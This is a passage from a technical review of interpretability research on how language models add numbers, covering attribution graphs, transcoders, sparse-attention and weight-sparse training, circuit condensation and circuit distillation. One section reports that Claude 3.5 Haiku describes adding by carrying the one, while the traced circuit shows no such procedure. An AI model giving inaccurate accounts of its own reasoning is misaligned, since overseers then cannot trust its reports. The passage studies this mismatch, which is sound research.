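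The feature does the same job in each of these texts, which is the subroutine kind of sharing and not a sign of entanglement. Someone who saw only the texts might still call it polysemantic, because astronomy, business costs and citations have little in common. Features are easy to misread from text. The researchers first thought that a 6 + 9 feature represented sums ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 usually came next. They found the mistake by looking at the grid of 10,000 sums, where a feature for sums ending in 5 would also respond to 7 + 8.

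The same addition features can also contribute either to a final answer or to a longer calculation. For the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it to output 9 immediately, but they also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate step. Other features, which detect the type of expression, favour the second route.

How the model recognises that a text calls for addition, and which numbers to add, remains unexplained.

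### The model's account of carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had arrived at 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The researchers traced the graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as for the shorter prompt, and no such procedure.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes the mismatch between the model's method of adding and its explanation of that method to the model learning the two skills differently. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which are mostly written for people who add in columns. It learns to do sums through adjustments to its weights that improve its predictions, and this process does not give it a description of the resulting circuit.

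The graph is incomplete, so a carry could still occur in the parts it leaves out. The model's explanation is still poor evidence of a carry, because the model would probably give the same explanation whatever method it had used.

### What the new description leaves out

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku reconstructed the MLP outputs with an average normalised error of 21.7%. Error nodes add the missing part back into the graph, but nobody knows what they represent. They influence later features but have no arrows leading into them, so a chain of causes traced backwards stops when it reaches one.

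The graphs also explain only some prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are successes. One reason for the failures is that the method holds attention patterns fixed. A graph can show that an attention head carried information about the 36 to the equals sign, but not why the head attended to the 36. This matters less for a short sum than for a multiple-choice question, where finding the right option may be most of the task.

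Training also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with five million features for a nine-billion-parameter open model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip.

A more serious problem is that a transcoder can produce the right outputs through a different computation from the model's. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the model and in the replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

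*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the training objective for cross-layer transcoders can favour circuits that misrepresent how a model computes. In a small network that computes known logical functions, the transcoders could represent multi-step circuits as sums of single-step circuits. These sums matched the network's behaviour but omitted its intermediate steps.

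The penalty formula shows why training can favor this. Suppose that layer 1 detects something and writes a vector, and layer 2 responds by writing another. A faithful description uses two features, one per layer. A single cross-layer feature in layer 1 could write both vectors, which would be less faithful but have a lower penalty. If both vectors have length 1, and c and the activations are also 1, the penalty (before multiplying by λ) is 2 tanh(1) = 1.52 for two features and tanh(√2) = 0.89 for one.

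Evidence from real language models is preliminary. For some behaviours, the circuits inferred using cross-layer transcoders differ sharply from those inferred using ordinary transcoders, which have a separate dictionary for each layer.

In the addition graph, this criticism probably affects some steps more than others. The mathematical limit prevents a transcoder from going directly from the two operands to "the sum ends in 5". But once the lookup features are active, adding their outputs can promote every number ending in 5, so the transcoder could merge or omit steps there without changing the answer. The interventions are stronger evidence for the division into two paths than for the exact sequence of steps within each.

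### Whether learned features are better than neurons

Ameisen and colleagues also compared learned features with neurons, in an 18-layer research model. They ignored neurons whose activations fell below a threshold, and learned features did better on every measure they used. Arora and colleagues point out that this omits a simpler comparison, in which neurons replace the learned features and the rest of the tracing method stays the same.

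Their own comparison of neurons and sparse autoencoder features used subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model had to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is", sometimes with other words in between. For each of four versions of the task, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons or features by estimated influence on the output. They then kept only the top-ranked units, replaced the rest with their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

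Two choices account for most of the difference from earlier results. Many studies, including the one by Stolfo and colleagues, had treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as neurons. Using actual neuron activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap.

This size comparison comes from a grammar task in which the model chooses between only two verb forms. A three-digit sum has hundreds of possible answers and may need far more neurons, judging by the 3,200 per operator in Llama-3-8B. But the result removes one reason to assume that neurons are unsuitable.

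Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) offer an explanation for why the two descriptions can look alike in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, each covering one layer. For every learned feature, they looked for a neuron that reads from and writes to nearly the same directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both. They call the features with a matching neuron "neuron features". In the later layers, these were a minority of the learned features but produced about half or more of all feature activations.

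They also trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The two transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, so a feature that reflects something real in the model should appear in both.

| Features in each transcoder | Features found in both | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 10,500 |

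When the dictionary was made about 30 times larger, the number of repeatable features only slightly more than doubled. At the largest size, about half of the repeatable features were not neuron features, so they were not all just copies of neurons. Neuron features accounted for only 13–25% of activations in these transcoders, much less than in many of the public transcoders. How closely a transcoder follows the neurons evidently depends on its training.

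Another test compared how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was about 0.3. Neuron features alone scored as high as the whole transcoder, while the other features alone scored about 0.05. Even the whole transcoder reproduces the layer's outputs much better than it reproduces the layer's responses to small changes. This is a limitation for circuit diagrams, which are meant to predict the effects of changes.

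Shabalin and Piotrowski tested addition using the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that Feucht and colleagues had found important for it. In three public transcoders for this model, most of the features writing to the same directions as these neurons were neuron features for them, and only these neuron features had strong effects on the answer. Removing their contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as large a drop as Feucht and colleagues had caused by removing the neurons. At this layer, switching from neurons to transcoder features mostly recovers the same neurons.

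The learned versions may still be cleaner. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, and neurons were easiest to interpret when strongly active. A transcoder may therefore isolate a neuron's main use and discard weaker activations with other meanings. Transcoders also represented specific two-word phrases much better than neurons did. In a test of 1,500 phrases, the chosen learned feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neuron almost never did.

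None of this directly tests the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which relies on a transcoder that works across layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski's main results concern single layers in models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In a preliminary analysis of two cross-layer transcoders, they found that features that made heavy use of later layers tended to resemble neurons less. Anthropic's researchers could check whether the 6 + 9 lookup feature matches a neuron, but outsiders can't, because the model's weights are not public.

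### Features that switch on after an intervention

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, identifies a different weakness, which arises when researchers use the graphs to predict the effects of interventions. A standard graph contains only the features that were active on the original prompt, so it cannot show the effect of any other feature that an intervention switches on.

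Li measured how often setting one feature to zero changes which features are active in the next layer, using public TopK autoencoders for two small Pythia models. In the main pair, for Pythia-70M, each autoencoder keeps at most 16 of 32,768 features at each position. The set of active features changed in 74–89% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. In those cases, features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the total change, measured by squared size.

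The proposed remedy, the margin graph, estimates how the intervention changes the score of every feature, including inactive ones, then reselects the top features. In the main pair, the median error in predicting the next layer's features fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

The margin graph predicted the model's output less well than the standard graph on subject–verb agreement, the only output test. Li attributes this to the autoencoder, in which features switching on and off cause a larger change than occurs in the model. Some of the sudden switching therefore comes from the autoencoder's description of the model rather than the model's computation.

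The size of the problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku is unknown. Its transcoder uses JumpReLU, so a feature that crosses its threshold jumps from zero to a substantial activation. Li found that features switching on or off accounted for only 5% of the change with plain ReLU, where activations rise smoothly from zero.

The researchers obtained the answer 98 by running the real model, so it does not depend on the graph's predictions. Something in the model must have promoted a final 8 after the intervention. If the features responsible were inactive on the original prompt, the graph for that prompt would not include them. This may be why the researchers could explain the loss of the 5 better than the appearance of the 8.

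### Splitting the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders start from activations. Parameter decomposition, which Shi and colleagues treat as a separate family of methods, splits the trained weights into components. It aims for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with the network needing as few of them as possible for any one input.

The rotated features A and B show what this could achieve. Suppose that a layer responds to A by writing a vector u and to B by writing a vector v. Its weight matrix is

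$$W = uA^\top + vB^\top$$

The entries of W mix the two features, but W is the sum of two simple components. Because A and B are perpendicular, an input containing only A uses only the first component. Splitting W this way separates the two computations whatever the angle between features and neurons, with no reconstruction error if the components add up exactly to W.

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed this approach among several that had shown initial success at small scale. A network trained on modular addition would be a suitable arithmetic test, because researchers already know its main parts. For the network with p = 113, a good decomposition should produce components that each serve one of the five frequencies, without anyone specifying the frequencies beforehand.

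## Models trained to be sparse

Transcoders and parameter decomposition describe a finished model in new units. Another option is to change the training so that the model has fewer connections to untangle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this approach under interpretability by design. Researchers have applied it to attention, by penalising links between token positions, and to the weights, by holding nearly all of them at zero. Only the work on attention includes a test on addition.

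### Two transformers that add

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers. Both had four layers with one attention head each, and a vocabulary of 13 tokens: the ten digits, "+", "=" and "?". One was an ordinary transformer. The other was penalized during training for every attention link, where one position reads from another.

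Both models add correctly, but the ordinary one spreads information about each digit across all positions. In the sparse one, each digit of the answer first attends to the digits in its own column. In the next layer it attends to a carry, but only if the sum has one. For 47 + 38 = 85, the pattern would be:

| Digit of the answer | First layer reads | Second layer reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
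| Units | 7 and 8 | Nothing | 5 |
| Tens | 4 and 3 | The carry from 7 + 8 | 8 |

For 42 + 36 = 78, the second layer would read nothing for either digit.

Ordinary attention can't switch off a link in this way, because it gives every earlier position at least a tiny weight. Draye and colleagues therefore added a gate to each link. The gate between positions i and j is open with probability

$$\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

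where $q_i$ is a vector computed at the reading position and $k_j$ a vector computed at the position it might read from. If their product is 3, the gate opens 95% of the time, and if it is −4, only 2% of the time. The penalty is the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of open gates. Because both vectors depend on the sum, a gate can open for 7 + 8 and stay shut for 2 + 6. A shut gate might then be how the tens position "knows" that there is no carry.

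This is close to the column method, and to what Quirke and Barez found in their small addition models. It also suggests that a transformer can learn addition without moving information diffusely, since the same architecture learned it both ways. But Draye and colleagues infer the method from attention patterns on example sums. They don't report cutting the carry link, which should change the answer from 85 to 75 if they are right. Attention patterns also can't show how the MLP layers turn 7 and 8 into a 5, or whether the neurons that do so are polysemantic.

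### The same penalty on pretrained models

Draye and colleagues then applied the penalty to two language models that had already finished their training. They continued training each model on ordinary text, minimising the expected number of open gates under the condition that the model's prediction error stay below a fixed limit:

$$\min \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

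Here $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$ and τ is the limit on the loss. Training increases the pressure toward sparse attention while the loss is below τ and reduces it when the loss is above. The chosen limits were slightly higher than the original losses.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on the loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
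| Attention links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Circuits for particular tasks also shrank. Accounting for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads in the sparse models than in the originals, and 5 to 97 times fewer links. The tasks included indirect object identification and completing code documentation. The task closest to arithmetic was continuing "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" with a later year, which requires comparing numbers but not adding them.

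The penalty also helps with a limitation of attribution graphs like those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can't show why a head attends where it does. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and looked at the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse version, five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original, which is too many to examine one by one.

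A penalty on attention would probably not help as much with sums in a model like Llama-3-8B. Six attention heads were already enough to carry the operands for most operators in that model, and the entanglement seems to be in the thousands of MLP neurons that produce the answer, which the penalty does not act on directly.

### Holding nearly all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also set most activations at each point in the network to zero, keeping about one in four.

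If superposition is why neurons are polysemantic, sparse weights should help in two ways. A model with a fixed number of nonzero weights can be much wider, which gives features more room. Features that lie at an angle to the axes also need more nonzero weights. If one neuron has to detect feature A from the opening example and another has to detect the perpendicular feature B, they need two weights in total when the features lie along the axes. They need four when the features are rotated by 45 degrees, because each neuron then has to read both coordinates. Rotating the residual stream is harmless in an ordinary transformer, but in a weight-sparse model it would make zero weights nonzero, so single coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels, are more likely to mean something.

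To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues gave every neuron and channel a switch. A part switched off is held at its average activation over the training text. With the model's weights fixed, they trained the switches to leave on as few parts as possible while keeping the error on one task low. Each task is a choice between two continuations, and the usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

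Across 20 tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had on average roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model (one whose weights were not constrained to be sparse) with a similar loss on Python code. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the 16-fold difference comes from counting edges, which are nonzero weights between two parts of the circuit. A dense circuit with 40 parts feeding into 40 others has up to 1,600 edges, while a sparse circuit with the same number of parts would have far fewer. The replication in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) avoids this problem by counting parts instead. In small models trained on children's stories, sparse models still had smaller circuits than dense ones for two pronoun tasks. For recognising questions, only two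 of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the advantage was smaller.

### A circuit that counts brackets

None of the 20 tasks is a sum. One involves counting, because the model has to close a Python list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. Another depends on whether a loop has one variable or two, which is counting only in a weak sense.

The bracket circuit starts with the opening-bracket token, which writes to three channels of the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 reads these channels through a single "open bracket" value. It attends equally to all positions so far, so it writes the average of that value over the context. A head in layer 4 then promotes "]]" if the average is above a threshold.

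In an example with made-up values, an opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. Ten tokens with one opening bracket average 0.1 and ten with two average 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates a flat list from a nested one. But a nested list of 40 tokens with the same two brackets averages only 0.05, which should lead the model to answer "]" by mistake. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found it in the full model. They also made the model close a flat list with "]]" by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

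Even in a model built to be readable, the model "counts" by comparing a proportion with a cut-off. Like a rule of thumb, this method gives the right answer on typical lists but has little to do with keeping a count. Sparse training made it possible for a person to see the shortcut and predict when it would fail. The knockout experiments on Llama-3-8B met a lower standard, since they let researchers predict which neurons a sum needs but not which wrong answer the model would give.

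The description is simpler than the model, though. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that contribute another 1,217. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day's work for each. The cleanest one, which decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, uses 9 of the 41 connections its components have.

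Some polysemanticity also remains in circuits for harder tasks, where Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that have other functions too, although much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes might be useful to the model, or that their models are still too narrow.

At a fixed size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Making the model wider improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, largely because graphics chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little speed from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier, but they hope for a series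 of them up to about the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

### Small circuits that misdescribe their own model

A small circuit found by pruning can still misrepresent the model. Drori replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense version that no model would learn from stories, in which the model should continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. When there are enough parts to choose from, switching off the right ones can apparently produce behaviour that the model doesn't have.

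Pruning also changed the function of some nodes. One node in a pruned circuit responded to the gender of the first name in a sentence, and the circuit used it to choose between "him" and "her". In the full model, the same node's activation at that position didn't depend on the first name.

Pruning can leave a circuit that follows a different rule from the full model. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the answer is the pronoun for the first person. Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two people had different genders, so choosing the opposite gender to the second person also gave the right answer. The full model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it was right on 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and got those sentences wrong. The same could easily happen with sums. If someone pruned only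 on sums without carries, as in the prompts used for *Modular Arithmetic*, a circuit that ignores carries would pass the test even if the model handles them.

Drori presents this as a problem with the pruning method, not with weight-sparse training. Drori also switched parts off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori concedes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, at about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A reply to the post proposes a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded parts to remove. A circuit would fail this test if it works only because the effects of certain removals cancel out.

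### Interpreting single weights

One way around the pruning problem is to study what individual weights do on ordinary text instead of looking for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They gave the most affected passages to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule was a short Python function, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

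To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and then everywhere except where it doesn't. If $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where rule f applies, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

The "inverse" is the recovery when the weight is restored only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has a high recovery and a low inverse. Suppose a rule applies only to numbers. Removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, restoring it on numbers lowers the loss to 2.002, and restoring it on everything else lowers the loss only to 2.009. The recovery is then 0.8 and the inverse is 0.1. The score is the lower of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.8 in this example. The pass mark was 0.75. The rule also had to apply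 to no more than half of all tokens, because the rule "always" would otherwise do well on recovery.

The four models were a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70M, a small dense model trained on general text. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight counts only if its average score over ten new samples of text passed by more than sampling noise could explain.

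| Model | Same text (%) | New text (%) | Ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The rate for Pythia-70M, a dense control, fell from 12% on the text that produced the rules to 5% on new text and almost nothing over the ten new samples. Drori's two models give the best comparison because they were trained on the same stories, and the sparse model's rate is about six times higher than the dense model's. Using other language models to write the rules shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

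Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider their rates a lower bound, because a short function over nearby tokens can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

In one of Gao and colleagues' case studies, a neuron in their model fires mostly on numerals and has only nine nonzero input weights. Several of these weights matter specifically for one-, two- or three-digit numerals. "Detects numbers" is therefore a fair label for the neuron, although its inputs also distinguish numbers by how they are written. The example gives no evidence that the neuron helps with calculation.

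The near-zero rates for dense models don't establish that their computations are entangled. A dense model can spread a simple computation over many weights, as with the rotated features, and then no single weight would have a simple description. Single weights may therefore be the wrong units for analyzing a dense model.

### Does a sparse model explain a dense one?

The main objection to all this work is that it changes the model it is supposed to explain. Training a transformer under a sparsity penalty to add column by column shows that column addition is learnable, but not that an ordinary transformer adds this way. The ordinary transformer in the same experiment moved information around differently.

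Draye and colleagues accept this and say they aim to reorganise the computation rather than preserve the original circuit. On indirect object identification and the task about years, the most important heads in the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40–50%. Individual attention links overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads matched at random. The sparse model started from GPT-2's own weights and kept nearly the same loss, so one trained from scratch would probably agree less with the original.

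Gao and colleagues have some evidence that sparse and dense models are similar. Long nested lists cause errors in both sparse models and dense models of similar ability, and largely the same tokens are hard for both to predict. But this evidence only covers behaviour. The clock and pizza networks both learned modular addition, and researchers had to look inside them to find out how far their methods differed.

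Their more direct answer is a set of "bridges" that link a new sparse model to an existing dense one. A bridge sits before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Its encoder translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and its decoder translates back. Gao and colleagues train the bridges and the sparse model together to predict text, to translate accurately, and to make hybrid models match the output of the dense model alone. A hybrid runs one of the two models up to some layer and the other from there on.

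The researchers tested the bridges on two behaviours of one four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that records whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave the models a double-quoted string, calculated the change that would make this channel match its value for a single-quoted string, and passed that change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. This had the intended effect on the dense model, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

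These results show that the dense model contains and uses the same information, in a form that the bridge can find. They are weaker evidence about how the dense model computes it, because changing the record of the quotation mark should affect the answer whichever neurons produced that record. The hybrid models provide stronger evidence, since each sparse layer has to do roughly the job of the dense layer it replaces. But two layers can do the same job with different internal parts, and the dispute about arithmetic is over those parts. A bridged model could divide the work of a late MLP layer into digit rules even if the dense layer used waves.

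Gao and colleagues describe their bridge results as preliminary, and Drori trained bridges but did not use them in any of the published results. Nobody in this line of work has yet tried bridges on sums. To save computation, Gao and colleagues suggest bridging a sparse model to a large one on a narrow set of prompts, and short sums would be a natural choice. It would be sensible to run the experiment at several levels of sparsity, as *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) does for a task in formal mathematics, with five levels from dense to 90% zeros and three training runs at each. If a sparse model bridged to GPT-J were also off by exactly 10 on the same sums, its circuit would be a much more credible account of how GPT-J adds.

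## Shrinking or distilling the circuit of an existing model

A researcher who wants a simpler addition circuit can slightly retrain an existing model so that a single behaviour uses fewer parts, instead of training a sparse model from scratch. Several recent methods do this or something close to it, and some produce much smaller circuits than searching the unchanged model does.

Shrinking or distilling a circuit can produce a cleaner mechanism, with fewer parts or parts that are easier to separate, but it faithfully explains the original model only if the new model still works the same way. For example, replacing all the arithmetic in Llama-3-8B with a hand-written program for column addition would give a perfectly clean mechanism without showing how Llama-3-8B adds. Retraining is a milder change, but it carries the same risk.

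### Cutting edges and healing the model

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers. GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges in this graph, and Qwen3-4B has 43,993. Every edge has a switch. An open edge carries the activation from the actual prompt, and a closed one carries the activation from a comparison prompt with a different right answer. The input to component r is

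$$x_r = \sum_{w} \left[ z_{wr}\, a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\, \tilde a_w \right]$$

where $a_w$ is what an earlier component w contributes on the actual prompt, $\tilde a_w$ is what it contributes on the comparison prompt, and $z_{wr}$ is 1 for an open edge and 0 for a closed one. All edges start open. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Rank the open edges by an estimate of how much closing each would change the output.
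2. Close the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, until the model gives nearly the original output probabilities through the edges that remain. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Test the result on new prompts. Accept the cut if accuracy on the task is within 5 percentage points of the full model's and prediction of other text is at most 5% worse. Otherwise, restore the previous state and try a cut half as large.

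For example, two accepted cuts of 30% would reduce 1,000 edges to 700 and then 490. If the next cut failed, the method would return to 490 and try closing 15%, which would leave about 417. It stops when even small cuts fail.

The third step trains the adapter to match the original model's probabilities, because an adapter trained on correct answers could learn a new way to do the task through the remaining edges. For a sum, these probabilities would include those of near misses. If the original model gave 95 a probability of 0.8 and 85 a probability of 0.1, the healed circuit would have to assign roughly the same probabilities. It could still compute them differently from the original model.

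Senthil Kumar tested the method on eight models with up to four billion parameters, using four tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, continuing a repeated pair of words, and completing code documentation. In 30 of the 32 model-task pairs, the condensed circuits were smaller than those the strongest published search method found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

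| Task | Average reduction in edges |
|---|---|
| Repeated words | 18.2 times |
| Indirect objects | 17.7 times |
| Subject–verb agreement | 5.1 times |
| Code documentation | 2.7 times |

The same loop without an adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. Most of the gain therefore comes from changing the model rather than from searching it better. The method succeeds in producing small circuits, but this search did not find them in the original model.

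### Minimal circuits and missing backups

A small circuit can be checked for unnecessary edges by testing every subset of its edges. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, whereas one with 400 edges has $2^{400}$, too many to test. Nineteen of the 96 runs ended with 13 edges or fewer. In 11 of these, no smaller subset could do the task. Seven of the other eight had one to three unnecessary edges, and the eighth kept 12 edges when 3 would have been enough.

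A minimal circuit isn't necessarily modular. When Senthil Kumar closed edges in pairs, every circuit tested had some pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. This is weak evidence of entanglement, because in 87% of the strong interactions the joint effect was smaller than the sum. That would be expected if closing the first edge had already removed most of the circuit's preference for the right answer.

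Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is the best test of faithfulness because researchers had already assigned roles to 26 attention heads. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of them among the 26. An equally accurate circuit in the unchanged model needed 61 heads and included 25 of the 26. Senthil Kumar therefore describes the condensed circuit as a sufficient part of the known mechanism rather than a reconstruction of it.

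The missing heads include three of the eight backup heads, which mostly take over when the main heads fail. A similar loss could matter more in Llama-3-8B's arithmetic, where many overlapping rules support the same answer. Condensation would probably remove much of this redundancy, making the computation look less distributed than it is.

Another test changed the information that certain heads pass on and checked whether the answer flipped as the known mechanism in GPT-2 predicts. The answer flipped in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in unmodified GPT-2. The condensed circuit follows the mechanism more closely, perhaps because closing the other edges removed routes that could counteract the change. Senthil Kumar cautions that circuit size may affect the comparison.

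In other respects the condensed circuits stay close to the originals, choosing the same answer on a median of 96.5% of new prompts. They also helped predict the original model's errors in 11 combinations with enough errors to test, all involving agreement or repeated words. Senthil Kumar ranked prompts by how narrowly the circuit preferred the right answer, then measured how often a random error ranked as riskier than a random correct answer. The median score was 0.894, where 0.5 is guessing. Circuits of the same size from the unchanged models scored 0.645, and the condensed circuits scored higher in 10 of the 11 cases. Larger circuits from the unchanged models scored 0.981, though in four cases the larger circuit was the entire graph.

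### Neurons hidden inside a node

Edge counts leave out everything that happens inside an MLP layer. This omission is tolerable when attention heads do most of the computation, as they seem to when a model identifies indirect objects, but it is serious for Llama-3-8B's arithmetic, where the dispute is over the neurons in the later MLP layers. A condensed addition circuit might consist of a few heads, two MLP layers and a dozen edges, but each of those layers has more than 14,000 neurons. The diagram would be equally compatible with explanations based on rules of thumb, waves and separate digit groups.

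Cutting edges could make the neurons more entangled. The adapter also changes MLP weights, and the method doesn't penalise complexity inside a node, so computation that relied on a cut edge could move into a layer that remains in the circuit. Senthil Kumar found that the largest individual weight changes were in MLP layers in all four model families. This doesn't prove that those layers became more entangled, but counting edges would not detect it if they did.

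*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes at several levels, from whole blocks down to individual neurons inside MLP layers. On an indirect-object task in Llama models, its method could remove much more of the attention structure than of the MLP blocks.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that 18 neurons and one attention head capture most of Pythia-1B's behaviour on subject–verb agreement. Part of this sparsity arose during ordinary training. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of training, using a diffuse set of neurons, and the circuit then shrank while accuracy barely changed. A circuit for addition is unlikely to shrink as far, because addition has many possible answers.

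### Copying a circuit into a smaller model

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Normally the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs and has to learn its own way of producing them. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) also trained the student's attention heads to behave like the corresponding heads in the teacher. Their teacher was a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and the students had one and three billion.

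To match student heads with teacher heads, Wadhwa and colleagues ablated each head and recorded the accuracy that remained. They paired each student head with the teacher head whose ablation had the most similar effect, measuring both effects from the student's starting accuracy. For example, if removing a student head lowers accuracy from 0.72 to 0.66, its best match would be a teacher head whose removal also leaves an accuracy of 0.66, even if the teacher started at 0.85 and lost about three times as much. Two heads can also have the same effect on accuracy but perform different functions. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the matching is heuristic.

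The activations of paired heads aren't directly comparable, since the two models use different coordinates and may have heads of different sizes. The training therefore compares relationships between prompts. For a batch of prompts, let K be the table of inner products between the student head's outputs on every pair of prompts, and L the same table for the teacher head. After centring both tables, the similarity is

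$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\langle K, L \rangle}{\lVert K \rVert\, \lVert L \rVert}$$

where $\langle K, L \rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The score is high if prompts that look alike to one head also look alike to the other. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs}} (1 - \text{CKA})$$

so the student has to give the teacher's answers and also raise the similarity of each pair.

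The main task was to say what a particular box contains after reading a list of objects and boxes. These are the results for the larger student:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with only circuit heads active |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| All weights, on the teacher's answers | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Circuit heads only, on the teacher's answers | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus similarity of whole layers | 0.79 | 0.78 |
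| The same, plus similarity of matched heads | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus similarity of randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.81 |

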